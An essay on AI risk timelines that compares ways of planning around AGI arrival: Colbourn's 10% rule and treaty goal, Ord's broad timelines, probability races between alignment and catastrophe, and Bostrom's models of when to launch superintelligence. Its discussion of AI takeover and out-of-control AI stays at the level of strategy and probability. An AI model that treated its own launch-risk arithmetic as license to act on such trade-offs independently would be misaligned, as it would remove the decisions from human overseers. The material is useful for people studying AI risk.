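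The task due on that date also changed between 2022 and 2026, from alignment to a global treaty banning superintelligent AI, because by then Colbourn was sure that nobody would solve alignment within the year. Colbourn (2023), in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, had already presented a global stop as the only reasonable hope, and doubted that anyone could make superintelligence safe, since less intelligent species don't keep control of more intelligent ones. A treaty may take less time than alignment, but countries would still need time to negotiate and enforce one, and the 2026 post doesn't estimate how much. A treaty would also leave alignment unsolved, and would delay AGI only for as long as countries obeyed it.

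Some readers doubted that the treaty was the right task for 2026. Under the LessWrong copy of *AI Risk timelines*, one commenter wanted to pause only after AI had made safety research about ten times faster, because so few people work on it. The commenter thought this could be done while adding at most 1% a year to existential risk. The reply was that keeping the risk that low would require developers to stop at roughly the present level of capability, which is itself a pause. Another commenter expected governments to do nothing until rogue AI had killed thousands or millions of people, because each would fear a rival continuing if it stopped.

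### From a chance of AGI to a chance of catastrophe

The risk of catastrophe that the 10% rule accepts depends on the conditional risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. In 2022, Colbourn cited a survey of people working on AI risk, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended was 30%. If that is the conditional risk, a 10% chance of AGI carries a 3% chance of catastrophe. Someone willing to accept a 10% chance of catastrophe could then set the deadline at the date when AGI has a 33% chance of having arrived, which is around 2030 on the Metaculus figures.

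The 3% is probably too low for AGI that comes early. Colbourn noted in *AGI x-risk timelines* that the people surveyed were presumably thinking of AGI well over ten years away, with more time to prepare, so they would have given a higher figure for AGI within ten years. He suggested a survey that asks for the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving and the probability of doom if it arrives in that year. Multiplying the second answer by 10% would give roughly the risk of catastrophe that a person accepts by adopting the rule.

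Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, quotes Colbourn as putting the chance of doom given AGI at about 90%, much higher than 30%. At that level, a 10% chance of AGI means a 9% chance of doom. Marcus Abramovitch, who commented on the 2026 post, put both the chance of AGI that year and the chance of doom given AGI at 10% or less. That makes the risk at most 1%, but Abramovitch still considers AI risk among the most important things to work on.

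One defender of the rule has argued that even a 10% chance of a 10% chance of extinction within five years would justify shutting down development immediately. This implies that the acceptable risk of catastrophe is at most 1%. At a 1% limit, someone who shared Colbourn's estimate of a 90% chance of catastrophe given AGI would need alignment to be solved by the date when the chance of AGI reaches 1.1%.

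### Why 10% and not 1%

Neither Hepburn nor Colbourn derives the 10%. Hepburn tells readers to "pick whatever makes sense to you here". The figure is convenient partly because forecasters often publish 80% intervals, so the 10% date is already available as the lower end.

The argument against using the median seems to apply to 10% as well. If the loss is permanent and covers everyone, a 10% chance of being late is very high, and safety standards in other industries allow far less. In another discussion, Colbourn gave 0.1% as an example of a "comfortable" risk of AI takeover. If the conditional risk is 90%, staying within 0.1% would mean being ready by the date when there is a 0.11% chance that AGI has arrived. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* uses a figure closer to that. It argues that a reasonable person must accept at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within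 five years, and that this is enough reason to worry about safety.

How much time a stricter figure removes depends on the arrival curve. For the forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance within 14 years and a 90% chance within 34, the 10% date is 5.8 years away on either a log-normal or a log-logistic curve. The 1% date is 2.8 years away on the log-normal curve and 2.2 on the log-logistic. Moving from 10% to 1% removes fewer years than moving from the median to 10%, but it at least halves the time left, and the answer starts to depend on a part of the curve that forecasters can hardly check.

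80,000 Hours argues for acting on a minority risk using the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. The example works because a passenger can usually take another flight easily. Preparing for AGI by the date when its probability reaches 1% might mean abandoning every project that takes longer than two or three years, including some that would help in the other 99% of cases. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, someone claims that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade is enough to justify effective altruists' current spending on it. A critic replies that this depends partly on how likely transformative AI is after this decade and on the yearly risk from other dangers.

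### What the forecasters were forecasting

The rule also needs a forecast of the right event. The commenter fergusq objected that the Metaculus questions behind Colbourn's date don't describe a dangerous system. To meet the definition in the "weak AGI" question, an AI has to

- pass a version of the Turing test, in which it must be mistaken for a human in conversation;
- match humans on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
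- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours.

The "strong AGI" question has harder tests, including assembling a model car from instructions, but fergusq saw no proof of generality in those either.

Colbourn agreed that his post had left out a step, in which AGI would automate AI research and so quickly lead to a lethal superintelligence. He also pointed out that Metaculus requires a single system to pass all the tests, and rules out one assembled from specialised parts. He thought a single system that could do such different things would be able to do many others. fergusq replied that a company could train one existing language model, such as GPT-5, on all the tasks at once, and that the resulting single system need not be any good at AI research. Colbourn accepted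 the point but noted that nobody seemed to have done this, even though it already looked possible.

They nearly agreed that a better question is when AI will be able to do AI research as well as the best people at AI companies. Colbourn warned that waiting for such a system to settle the forecast could mean passing the point of no return. fergusq thought the question would also be hard to word. Metaculus already has a question on when an AI could build a programming system that can write speech-recognition software from scratch. Some forecasters think AI can do this already, because any modern coding model can assemble a standard program from public data. Others apparently take "from scratch" to mean a new design, so averaging the two groups' dates mixes forecasts of different events.

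If a system passes the weak tests years before any AI can automate research, Colbourn's date is too early. The date from the strong question could instead be too late, because an AI might automate research without being able to assemble a model car. Colbourn stressed that his 10% came from thousands of forecasters, not from effective altruists. Yarrow Bouchard, another critic, answered that the people who use Metaculus and Manifold overlap heavily with the effective altruism movement, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

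### When the date passes

Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and no treaty bans superintelligence. If the year also ends without AGI, that will be only weak evidence about whether Colbourn's 10% was right, because a 10% forecast implies that AGI will fail to arrive nine times out of ten. Someone who began the year undecided between a 10% chance of AGI in 2026 and a 0.1% chance should lower their confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to 47%.

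The public may draw a stronger conclusion, and campaigners who publicise 10% dates will usually look wrong even when their probabilities are accurate. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. Nine months later, in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) corrected press coverage and explained that they had never been confident of AGI in 2027. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 comes and the situation feels much as it did when the post appeared. One reader replied that most people with fairly short timelines think AGI is most likely to arrive between about 2032 and 2037, so they already expect a quiet 2028.

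Colbourn has also bet money on a date. In 2024, Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn agreed to pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. In the comments, Colbourn said he would have preferred a five-year term and gave humanity about an even chance of surviving that long. Losing the bet would therefore be only modest evidence against his view, though it would fit better with Grilo's estimate that the risk of extinction is one in ten million each year.

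If 2026 passes without AGI, the treaty is overdue, because it was meant to be in place before the risk rose above 10%. A planner might instead accept a new 10% risk, counted from January 2027. The new deadline would be the date by which AGI originally had a 19% chance of arriving, which falls in 2028 if Metaculus's figure for 2029 is used to extend the curve. Seven such allowances in a row give a 52% chance that AGI arrives before the protection does, slightly worse than the 50% chance from planning for the median from the start.

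*Enough about AI timelines* recommends choosing work that doesn't depend on the date, and gives PauseAI's campaign as an example. People who want a treaty as soon as possible can do the same thing in January 2027 as in December 2026. But a researcher's choice between a two-year project and a ten-year one depends on how likely AGI is in each year after the 10% date, so that date doesn't help once it has passed.

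## The view that plans should use the whole curve

A plan built around the 10% date ignores the rest of the forecast. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, about 20% within five, 50% by 2038 and 90% within a century. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if misaligned, and that double the pace of scientific and technological progress. Someone who planned only around his 10% date would drop every project that takes longer than three years. But his median is twelve years away, so a ten-year project has a better than even chance of finishing in time.

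If a project is worthless when late, its expected value is its on-time value multiplied by its chance of being on time. Ord gives the example of a book, which he thinks takes about five years from the first plans to any real influence. His forecast implies a one-in-five chance that the book comes too late, so it keeps 80% of its value. A ten-year project keeps more than half, so it is a better choice than a two-year project if it would do at least twice as much good. His examples of slow but valuable work include founding a research field, training students and rising through a government department. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI comes early.

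This view is compatible with wanting a solution by the 10% date. Meeting that date would limit the risk people run before they have a solution, while Ord asks which work is worth starting when they may not have one by then. People could miss the date, survive, and still need the ten-year project.

Ord thinks the forecast should be wide because well-informed people disagree and many of them are unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is known for expecting AGI soon. His forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030, but its 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A plan that assumed the most likely term would be wrong about two times in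 three. Such a plan might also fail because different companies, techniques and governments could be in the lead by 2035.

### Whether effort counts for more if AGI comes early

One reader of *Broad Timelines* accepted the wide forecast but argued that most people should still focus on AGI arriving early. The reader gave a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The reader argued that in those cases few other people will have had time to help, the companies and methods that matter are probably the ones we can already see, and the danger is greater. The reader also expected work aimed at early AGI to remain useful if AGI came late, and work aimed at late AGI to transfer less well. Someone else objected that AI companies also use the assumption of early AGI to justify advancing the technology, which does harm if AGI is not close.

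Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, had already put much of the reader's argument into a formula. It compares a little extra safety work for AI that comes within 20 years with the same amount of work for AI that comes 20 to 70 years from now. Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten, so Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. An extra year of research then adds less when other people will do more. The value of work for early AI, divided by the value of work for late AI, is

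p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where S stands for soon and L for later, p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will do before they need the solution. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and their medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. They thought early AI only about a fifth as likely, yet extra work on it came out three times as valuable, mainly because late AI would receive ten times as much work in total.

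That result assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tries the opposite assumption, in which the field grows exponentially and a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost whenever people need the solution. The formula then uses the work each problem has received so far instead of the total future work. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours late AI. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two. The individual estimates also varied widely. The first formula would give a ratio of 0.12 if every term took its lowest estimate and 153 if every term took its highest.

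A more recent calculation applies similar weights to a career decision. It starts from an estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will be made, then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
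| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Someone might spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. If their impact without the degree is 100, the degree raises it to 103 under the unweighted shares but lowers it to about 74 under the weighted ones. Whether the degree increases their impact therefore depends on the weights, which the person who chose them says could be totally wrong.

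Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds a consideration against favoring short timelines, which is how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. Two researchers estimated this for AI that automates AI research by 2027, by 2035 or by 2045. Both rated the 2035 future highest, at 29% and 54% more valuable than the 2027 one. They thought a small group would be more likely to seize power if such AI arrived early and suddenly, and authoritarian governments would be more likely to lead if it arrived late. By their estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

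Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would manage this. Funders probably wouldn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. The two researchers say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

### Which work to do first

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the value of work also depends on its type. Research done decades ahead may address the wrong danger, or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness, and thought it could plausibly make specific research worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. Recruiting people is worth more when done early, because recruits bring in further recruits, and one hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Correcting a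 movement's course and learning skills are also worth more when done early. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before.

In 2014 Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on building capacity and then turn to specific research. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, which makes the wait less than half as long as it was in 2014. The decade he set aside for building capacity is also over, so the same reasoning now favours direct research much more than it did.

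Waiting for resources to grow can still be worthwhile. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism movement at 10% to 25% a year, which would multiply its resources by 2.6 to 9.3 over ten years. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that the movement's funding grew by roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, but argues that funders should probably spend more now.

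It is also worse to expect AGI too late than too early. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people who prepare for early AGI can change plans if it doesn't come, but they may have no time to change if they prepare for late AGI and it comes early. The exceptions are things like building a community, which nobody can rush at the end.

Very few people can plan their work around a whole probability distribution. One writer on AI governance thinks that individuals do better to pick a year and aim to solve their part of the problem by then, while large funders spread their money over many dates. Ord takes a similar view in an interview with Wiblin (2026). He grants that work for early AGI is more concrete and more neglected, but rejects the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He would prefer different people to specialise in different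 dates. A single date is still useful to one researcher, as long as the others don't all choose the same one.

People disagree about how well the field already does this. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk are betting too heavily on an early arrival. One of his readers thinks that people who work on problems other than alignment give an early arrival too little weight, because their research seldom explains how anyone would solve those problems if AGI came soon.

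### A race between two uncertain dates

Nobody knows how long it will take to solve alignment, so the dates of a solution and of a catastrophe are both uncertain. A planner can ask how likely it is that a solution comes into use before a catastrophe, instead of asking when the cumulative risk reaches a limit.

Take each future year in turn. Multiply the probability that the solution comes into use in that year by the probability that no catastrophe has happened by then, and add up the results. With ever shorter slices of time, the sum becomes an integral:

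P(solution first) = ∫ s(t) × (1 − F(t)) dt

Here s(t) is the probability per year that the solution comes into use at time t, as seen from today, and F(t) is the cumulative risk while no solution is in use. The formula assumes that the date of the solution and the date of the catastrophe are independent.

If both rates are constant, the integral has a simple answer. With a solution rate of a and a hazard rate of h,

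P(solution first) = a / (a + h)

If the yearly chance of a solution is 5% and the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2%, the chance that the solution comes first is 5/7, or about 71%, because in any short period the solution is two and a half times as likely to arrive as the catastrophe. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so doubling the speed of research raises the chance to 83%, and so does halving the hazard.

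With a hazard of 2% a year, the cumulative risk reaches the 5% limit after 2.6 years, and the solution has only a 12% chance of being in use by that deadline. Someone who looked only at the deadline might give up on research that will probably succeed. But the 71% chance of success still leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe, nearly six times the limit. To bring the total risk down to 5% at the same hazard, researchers would need a 38% chance of success each year.

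Lead time lowers the chance of success. If the 5% refers to finding the idea, and putting the finished idea into use takes another five years, the world also has to survive those five years. The chance of that is about 90%, which lowers the overall chance of success from 71% to 65%.

Two people can agree on the 10% date and still differ widely on the chance that alignment is solved before a catastrophe. Dora thinks the hazard is constant at 1.05% a year, and Emil thinks it rises with the square of time. Both expect the cumulative risk to reach 10% in ten years, so a 10% limit gives them the same deadline. But if the yearly chance of a solution is 5%, the probability that the solution comes first is 83% on Dora's curve and 59% on Emil's. The difference comes almost entirely from the years after the deadline. A research programme that takes 25 years has a 77% chance of finishing before the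 catastrophe if Dora is right, and 19% if Emil is.

*Safety timelines*, a 2022 post from the research group Apart Research, uses actual forecasts to simulate the race between AGI and alignment. Fourteen people had met in London to compare their dates for AGI, but very few had estimated a date for solving alignment. Those who offered one settled on about 2037. *Safety timelines* puts a bell curve around that date, with a standard deviation of ten years, and draws dates at random from it and from Metaculus's forecast for "weak AGI". Alignment is solved first in 59% of the draws.

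The solution curve is the weak part of this estimate because it rests on guesses by a handful of people and gives about a 7% chance that alignment was solved before 2022, which it was not. A reader of *Safety timelines* suggested starting instead from records of how long comparable research projects have taken. That would rest on data, although people would disagree about which projects are comparable.

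Another reader doubted that the dates of a solution and a catastrophe are independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cautious, with an 8% yearly chance of a solution and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, or reckless, with 2% and 3.5%. The average rates are still 5% and 2%, but the chance that the solution comes first is 65%, not 71%. If rapid AI progress instead speeds up both alignment research and the danger, so that the 8% chance of a solution comes with the 3.5% chance of catastrophe, and the 2% with the 0.5%, the chance is 75%. Getting a reliable answer from the formula therefore requires knowing what links the two dates.

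### A simulated race

A professional modeller built a more elaborate model of the race for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. It builds on a 2021 model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps that would all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's model doesn't include when each step happens, so it can't represent a solution that arrives between steps.

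The modeller kept Carlsmith's steps and gave each a duration. The model has three possible outcomes, which are out-of-control AI, alignment, and an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic or permanent totalitarian rule. Alignment here means a solution so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero. The computer runs the model thousands of times, drawing dates from the modeller's own 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk, and counts how often each outcome comes first.

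Including timing cut the estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. The simulation takes into account the roughly one-fifth of survey answers that put alignment strictly before catastrophe. Comparing only the medians would suggest that alignment comes just too late, since the median date was 2060 for alignment and between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe.

The fall of about a third overstates how much safer the world looks. Much of the lost probability moved to other disasters that would destroy civilisation before an AI could. The estimate was also bound to fall, because the new model adds events that could prevent an AI catastrophe and none that could cause one. And if the people surveyed had already allowed for progress on alignment when they estimated the risk, the model counts that progress twice.

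The modeller, who claims no expertise in AI risk, lists several other weaknesses:

- Money or expertise may limit alignment research more than time does.
- Alignment may take many steps, while the model treats it as a single event.
- Governments may respond to the danger by raising or cutting research funding, which the model leaves out.
- Some survey questions were ambiguous, and the model assumes that anyone who gave no date for alignment thinks it impossible.

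Treating alignment as a single event may make the estimate too high. In a rough variant of the model, people could also escape catastrophe by developing a test that shows whether an AI is aligned before they give it any power, and the risk fell substantially further. The modeller left this variant out of the main results for lack of confidence in the details.

### Planning for the worlds where alignment succeeds

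Some people go further and plan mainly for the futures in which alignment works, which tend to be those with more time. In the race with yearly rates of 5% for a solution and 2% for catastrophe, the catastrophe would come after 50 years on average if nobody ever found a solution. That average is 64 years among the cases where the solution comes first and 14 years among those where the catastrophe does.

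One advocate of this approach gives a 70% chance that AGI arrives within 20 years, but makes strategic plans for about 30. This is because the advocate thinks that in more than 80% of worlds with a good outcome, people gain over five extra years, either by agreeing to hold off building AGI or by partly solving alignment and using an AI of limited ability to negotiate a delay.

The value of additional alignment work depends on how much it changes the odds of success, so the fact that most successes happen in worlds where AGI comes late doesn't prove that work should go there. Suppose AGI is equally likely to come early or late, and alignment succeeds 50% of the time if it comes early and 90% if it comes late. Almost two thirds of the successes are then in the late worlds, but most of those would have happened without any extra help.

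People often assume that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shape on which extra effort does little when success is nearly hopeless or nearly certain. The gain from a small effort is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. In the example, that is 0.25 for early AGI and 0.09 for late AGI, so work aimed at early AGI does almost three times as much good. For a pessimist who puts the chances at 10% and 50%, the two values are reversed, and work aimed at late AGI does more. Delaney describes how people with a low P(doom) have reason to concentrate on unusually early arrivals, where most of the remaining danger lies, while people with a very high P(doom) have reason to concentrate on late arrivals, where they still have a chance.

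The pessimist's version resembles "playing to your outs", the advice that a losing card player should assume the one card that could still win the game will turn up, because otherwise nothing they do matters. One critic answers that this works only for a player who knows what all the winning cards are. When a player merely hopes the next few turns will go better than expected, the critic writes, playing for that nearly always does worse than ordinary good play. A researcher who decides that scenarios with early AGI are hopeless and gives up on them could be making that mistake, since the judgement may be wrong.

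Planners also risk counting on time that nobody has secured. The advocate of the 30-year plan recognises this and concludes that securing the extra years is urgent. If everyone adopts the long plan and nobody works on delaying AGI, it still has a 70% chance of arriving before the plan is two-thirds complete.

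## The view that the limit depends on the cost of waiting

A fixed limit on risk is useful only if some plan can stay within it. Suppose a government could launch a superintelligence today with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and safety research lowers this chance by a tenth of its current value each year. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics or a rival's unsafe AI, carry a 1.5% risk of catastrophe each year until a safe superintelligence ends them. If the limit is 5%, the government has to wait 13 years before launching. By then, there is an 18% chance that the other dangers will have caused a catastrophe, so no launch date keeps the total risk within the limit.

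The 20% is the launch risk, the probability of catastrophe if someone deploys a superintelligence on a chosen date. The launch risk falls as safety improves, while the cumulative risk from everything else rises. The probability of avoiding both is the probability of avoiding one multiplied by the probability of avoiding the other.

| Launch after | Launch risk | Cumulative risk before launch | Total risk |
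|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20.0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 7.3% | 18.2% |
| 15 years | 4.1% | 20.3% | 23.6% |

Because waiting five years makes the government's country safer but waiting fifteen makes it less safe, people who hold the third view set no limit in advance. They would launch when another year of waiting would do more harm than the extra safety work would do good.

A simple model of deployment risk from 2021 turns this into a rule for humanity as a whole. If other dangers have a constant hazard rate h and the launch risk shrinks at a constant rate r, the best moment to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to

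q = h / (h + r)

For a risk that falls by 10% a year, r is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. In the government's case q is 12.5%, which the launch risk reaches after 4.4 years. If the other dangers carried a risk of only 0.1% a year, waiting would be much less dangerous, and the launch should be delayed until its risk fell to about 1%. The model also implies that if the yearly risk from other dangers never drops below some fixed level above zero, people should eventually launch however dangerous the system is, because otherwise they are certain to die out.

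The rule gives different answers to different people. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the risk from launching fell to about 9%, even if waiting for that risk to reach 1% were best for humanity. A new safety technique could then do harm. If it cut the risk from 12% to 6%, the government would launch right away instead of waiting a few more years.

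### Counting only people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies similar reasoning to individual lives. It takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, so on this view waiting does harm even if humanity as a whole is in no danger. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient could wait in case a better surgeon becomes available, but might die first.

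Bostrom begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

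(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. This limit is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%.

In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed to a footnote that allows P(doom) to mean the expected fraction of the population that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years of life is as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone. The reader thinks nearly everyone would find the first option horrible, and that the second is worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the formula shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ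 morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers are the same. The reader answered that the same equivalence holds in the paper's later models, at lower levels of risk.

### When another year stops being worth it

In Bostrom's second model, the launch can wait while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007. If the launch risk is p₀ today, a launch in t years gives an expected remaining life of

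E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the launch risk at which to stop waiting:

q = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, so that r is 0.0513. Then q is 0.0243/0.0763, or 31.8%. The wait is ln(0.5/0.318)/0.0513, or 8.8 years. The reader who objected to the footnote had coded the model and correctly reported a launch at 32% risk and a life expectancy of 774 years.

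The first year of waiting lowers the launch risk by 2.5 percentage points, which adds 35 years to life expectancy, and people also gain the year itself. But 2.5% of them die that year, and each loses the 700 years that an immediate launch would have given on average. That is an average loss of 17.5 years across the whole population. Once the launch risk has fallen to 32%, another year of waiting gains about 23 years and loses about 24.

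The best launch date is only slightly better than many others. Launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting until the best date, in 8.8 years, adds about a tenth. Waiting 20 years would still give 713 years and would cut the launch risk to 18%. So someone who cares even slightly about anything besides their own life expectancy has good reason to wait well past the model's best date.

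Another commenter worried that the launch would never come. If the model gives a three-year delay, and people who still have 40 years left to live run it again a year later, the result might be three years again. It would be two years, because safety improves during the year of waiting while the stopping level q stays the same. But Bostrom does think the delay could become endless if the people with influence are never very old or very sick, since each new group of them may prefer to wait for decades.

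### How the speed of safety research changes the wait

The stopping formula explains why very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. The table starts from a launch risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk at which to stop waiting | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

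If the risk falls by only 1% a year, a year of waiting removes half a percentage point of launch risk while 2.5% of people die, so waiting isn't worth it. In the model, launching immediately is best whenever the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year. If the risk falls by 90% a year, people should wait for a much safer launch, but that takes less than two years. The longest wait is 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 7.5% a year.

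At higher starting risks, slow progress can justify a much longer wait. For a 99% launch risk that falls by 0.1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 58 years. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but a reader who reran the model pointed out that the formula gives 31.4.

This makes the rate of safety progress at least as important as P(doom). At a launch risk of 50%, raising the rate from 2% to 5% a year changes the answer from launching now to waiting almost nine years. Nobody has measured that rate for a superintelligence, and it may not be constant.

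### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes how the model values years of life. Each row below adds one assumption to those above it. In every row, the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
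| Extra years have diminishing value | 8.4 years | 21% |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one today. Discounting therefore shrinks the value of living for 1,400 years much more than the value of living for 40. It lengthens the best wait by only two years, but it greatly lowers the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. By Bostrom's formulas, that risk is 97% for a person who cares as much about their thousandth year as about next year, and 44% for a person who discounts at 3%.

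A better life after the launch makes people less willing to wait, but only up to a point. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the best wait in this case would be about 3.6 years. Only the chance of reaching that life would then matter, and waiting improves that chance as long as the launch risk falls faster than people die.

The last row assumes that people are cautious about gambling with their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even though on average they would live just as long as if they refused. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. People this cautious would still launch at a risk of 21%.

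In all these models, a failed launch counts as death and nothing worse. One commenter objected that AI might instead leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. If some failures are worse than death, the launch should wait longer than it does in these models.

### A pause at the end

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, and safety research may go faster once researchers can study the finished system, so Bostrom divides the future into stages. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the launch risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

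If the launch risk is 50% today, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI becomes possible, which brings the risk down to about 20%. After that, research lowers the risk too slowly to justify the deaths that would occur during a longer pause. If people could also speed up AI development, the better plan would be to build AGI immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch five years sooner, at a risk of 26%.

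That advice depends on a burst of progress after AGI arrives, whose size and length Bostrom assumed. It also depends on someone being able to pause. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could pause for as long as its lead lasts without the dangers of a government ban, but he notes that present leads are only a few months. To pause for 1.3 years, a developer would need its rivals' agreement.

The stages also leave out any danger from the finished system before its launch. In Gan's model, by contrast, each month of development carries some risk, so neither an early pause nor a late one is always better. Knowledge gained in an early pause protects more of the remaining development, but it loses value as models change. Safety research can be more productive in a late pause, when models are stronger, but the earlier period is left unprotected.

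With safety tests, the launch date would depend on the results instead of being fixed in advance. In Bostrom's version, a system's probability of failing a test equals its launch risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone still passes 80% of the time. Even such weak tests help a little. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. But tests are useful only if the people in charge would delay a launch after a failure.

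Medical progress would also lengthen the best wait, because fewer people would die during it. Halving the yearly death rate before the launch would raise the best wait from 9.4 to about 15 years for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. One commenter complained that the paper never estimates how likely such progress is without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine or in cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would favour a slower launch, but he thought longevity research had been slow so far and that few people choose cryonics.

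### People who do not exist yet

The 2021 model and Bostrom's have nearly the same stopping formula, but the harm from waiting is human extinction in the 2021 model and individual deaths in Bostrom's. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the 2021 model gives a wait of about 38 years and a launch risk just under 1%. Bostrom's gives 9.4 years and 19%. About 61% of the people now alive would die during the longer wait. Far fewer would die during the shorter one, but the launch would be about twenty times as likely to end humanity.

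Bostrom chose the person-affecting view openly and left the other for later work, but many readers still objected. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that even people now alive want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so concern for children and concern for parents might roughly cancel out. He conceded that a wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, and said the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible position.

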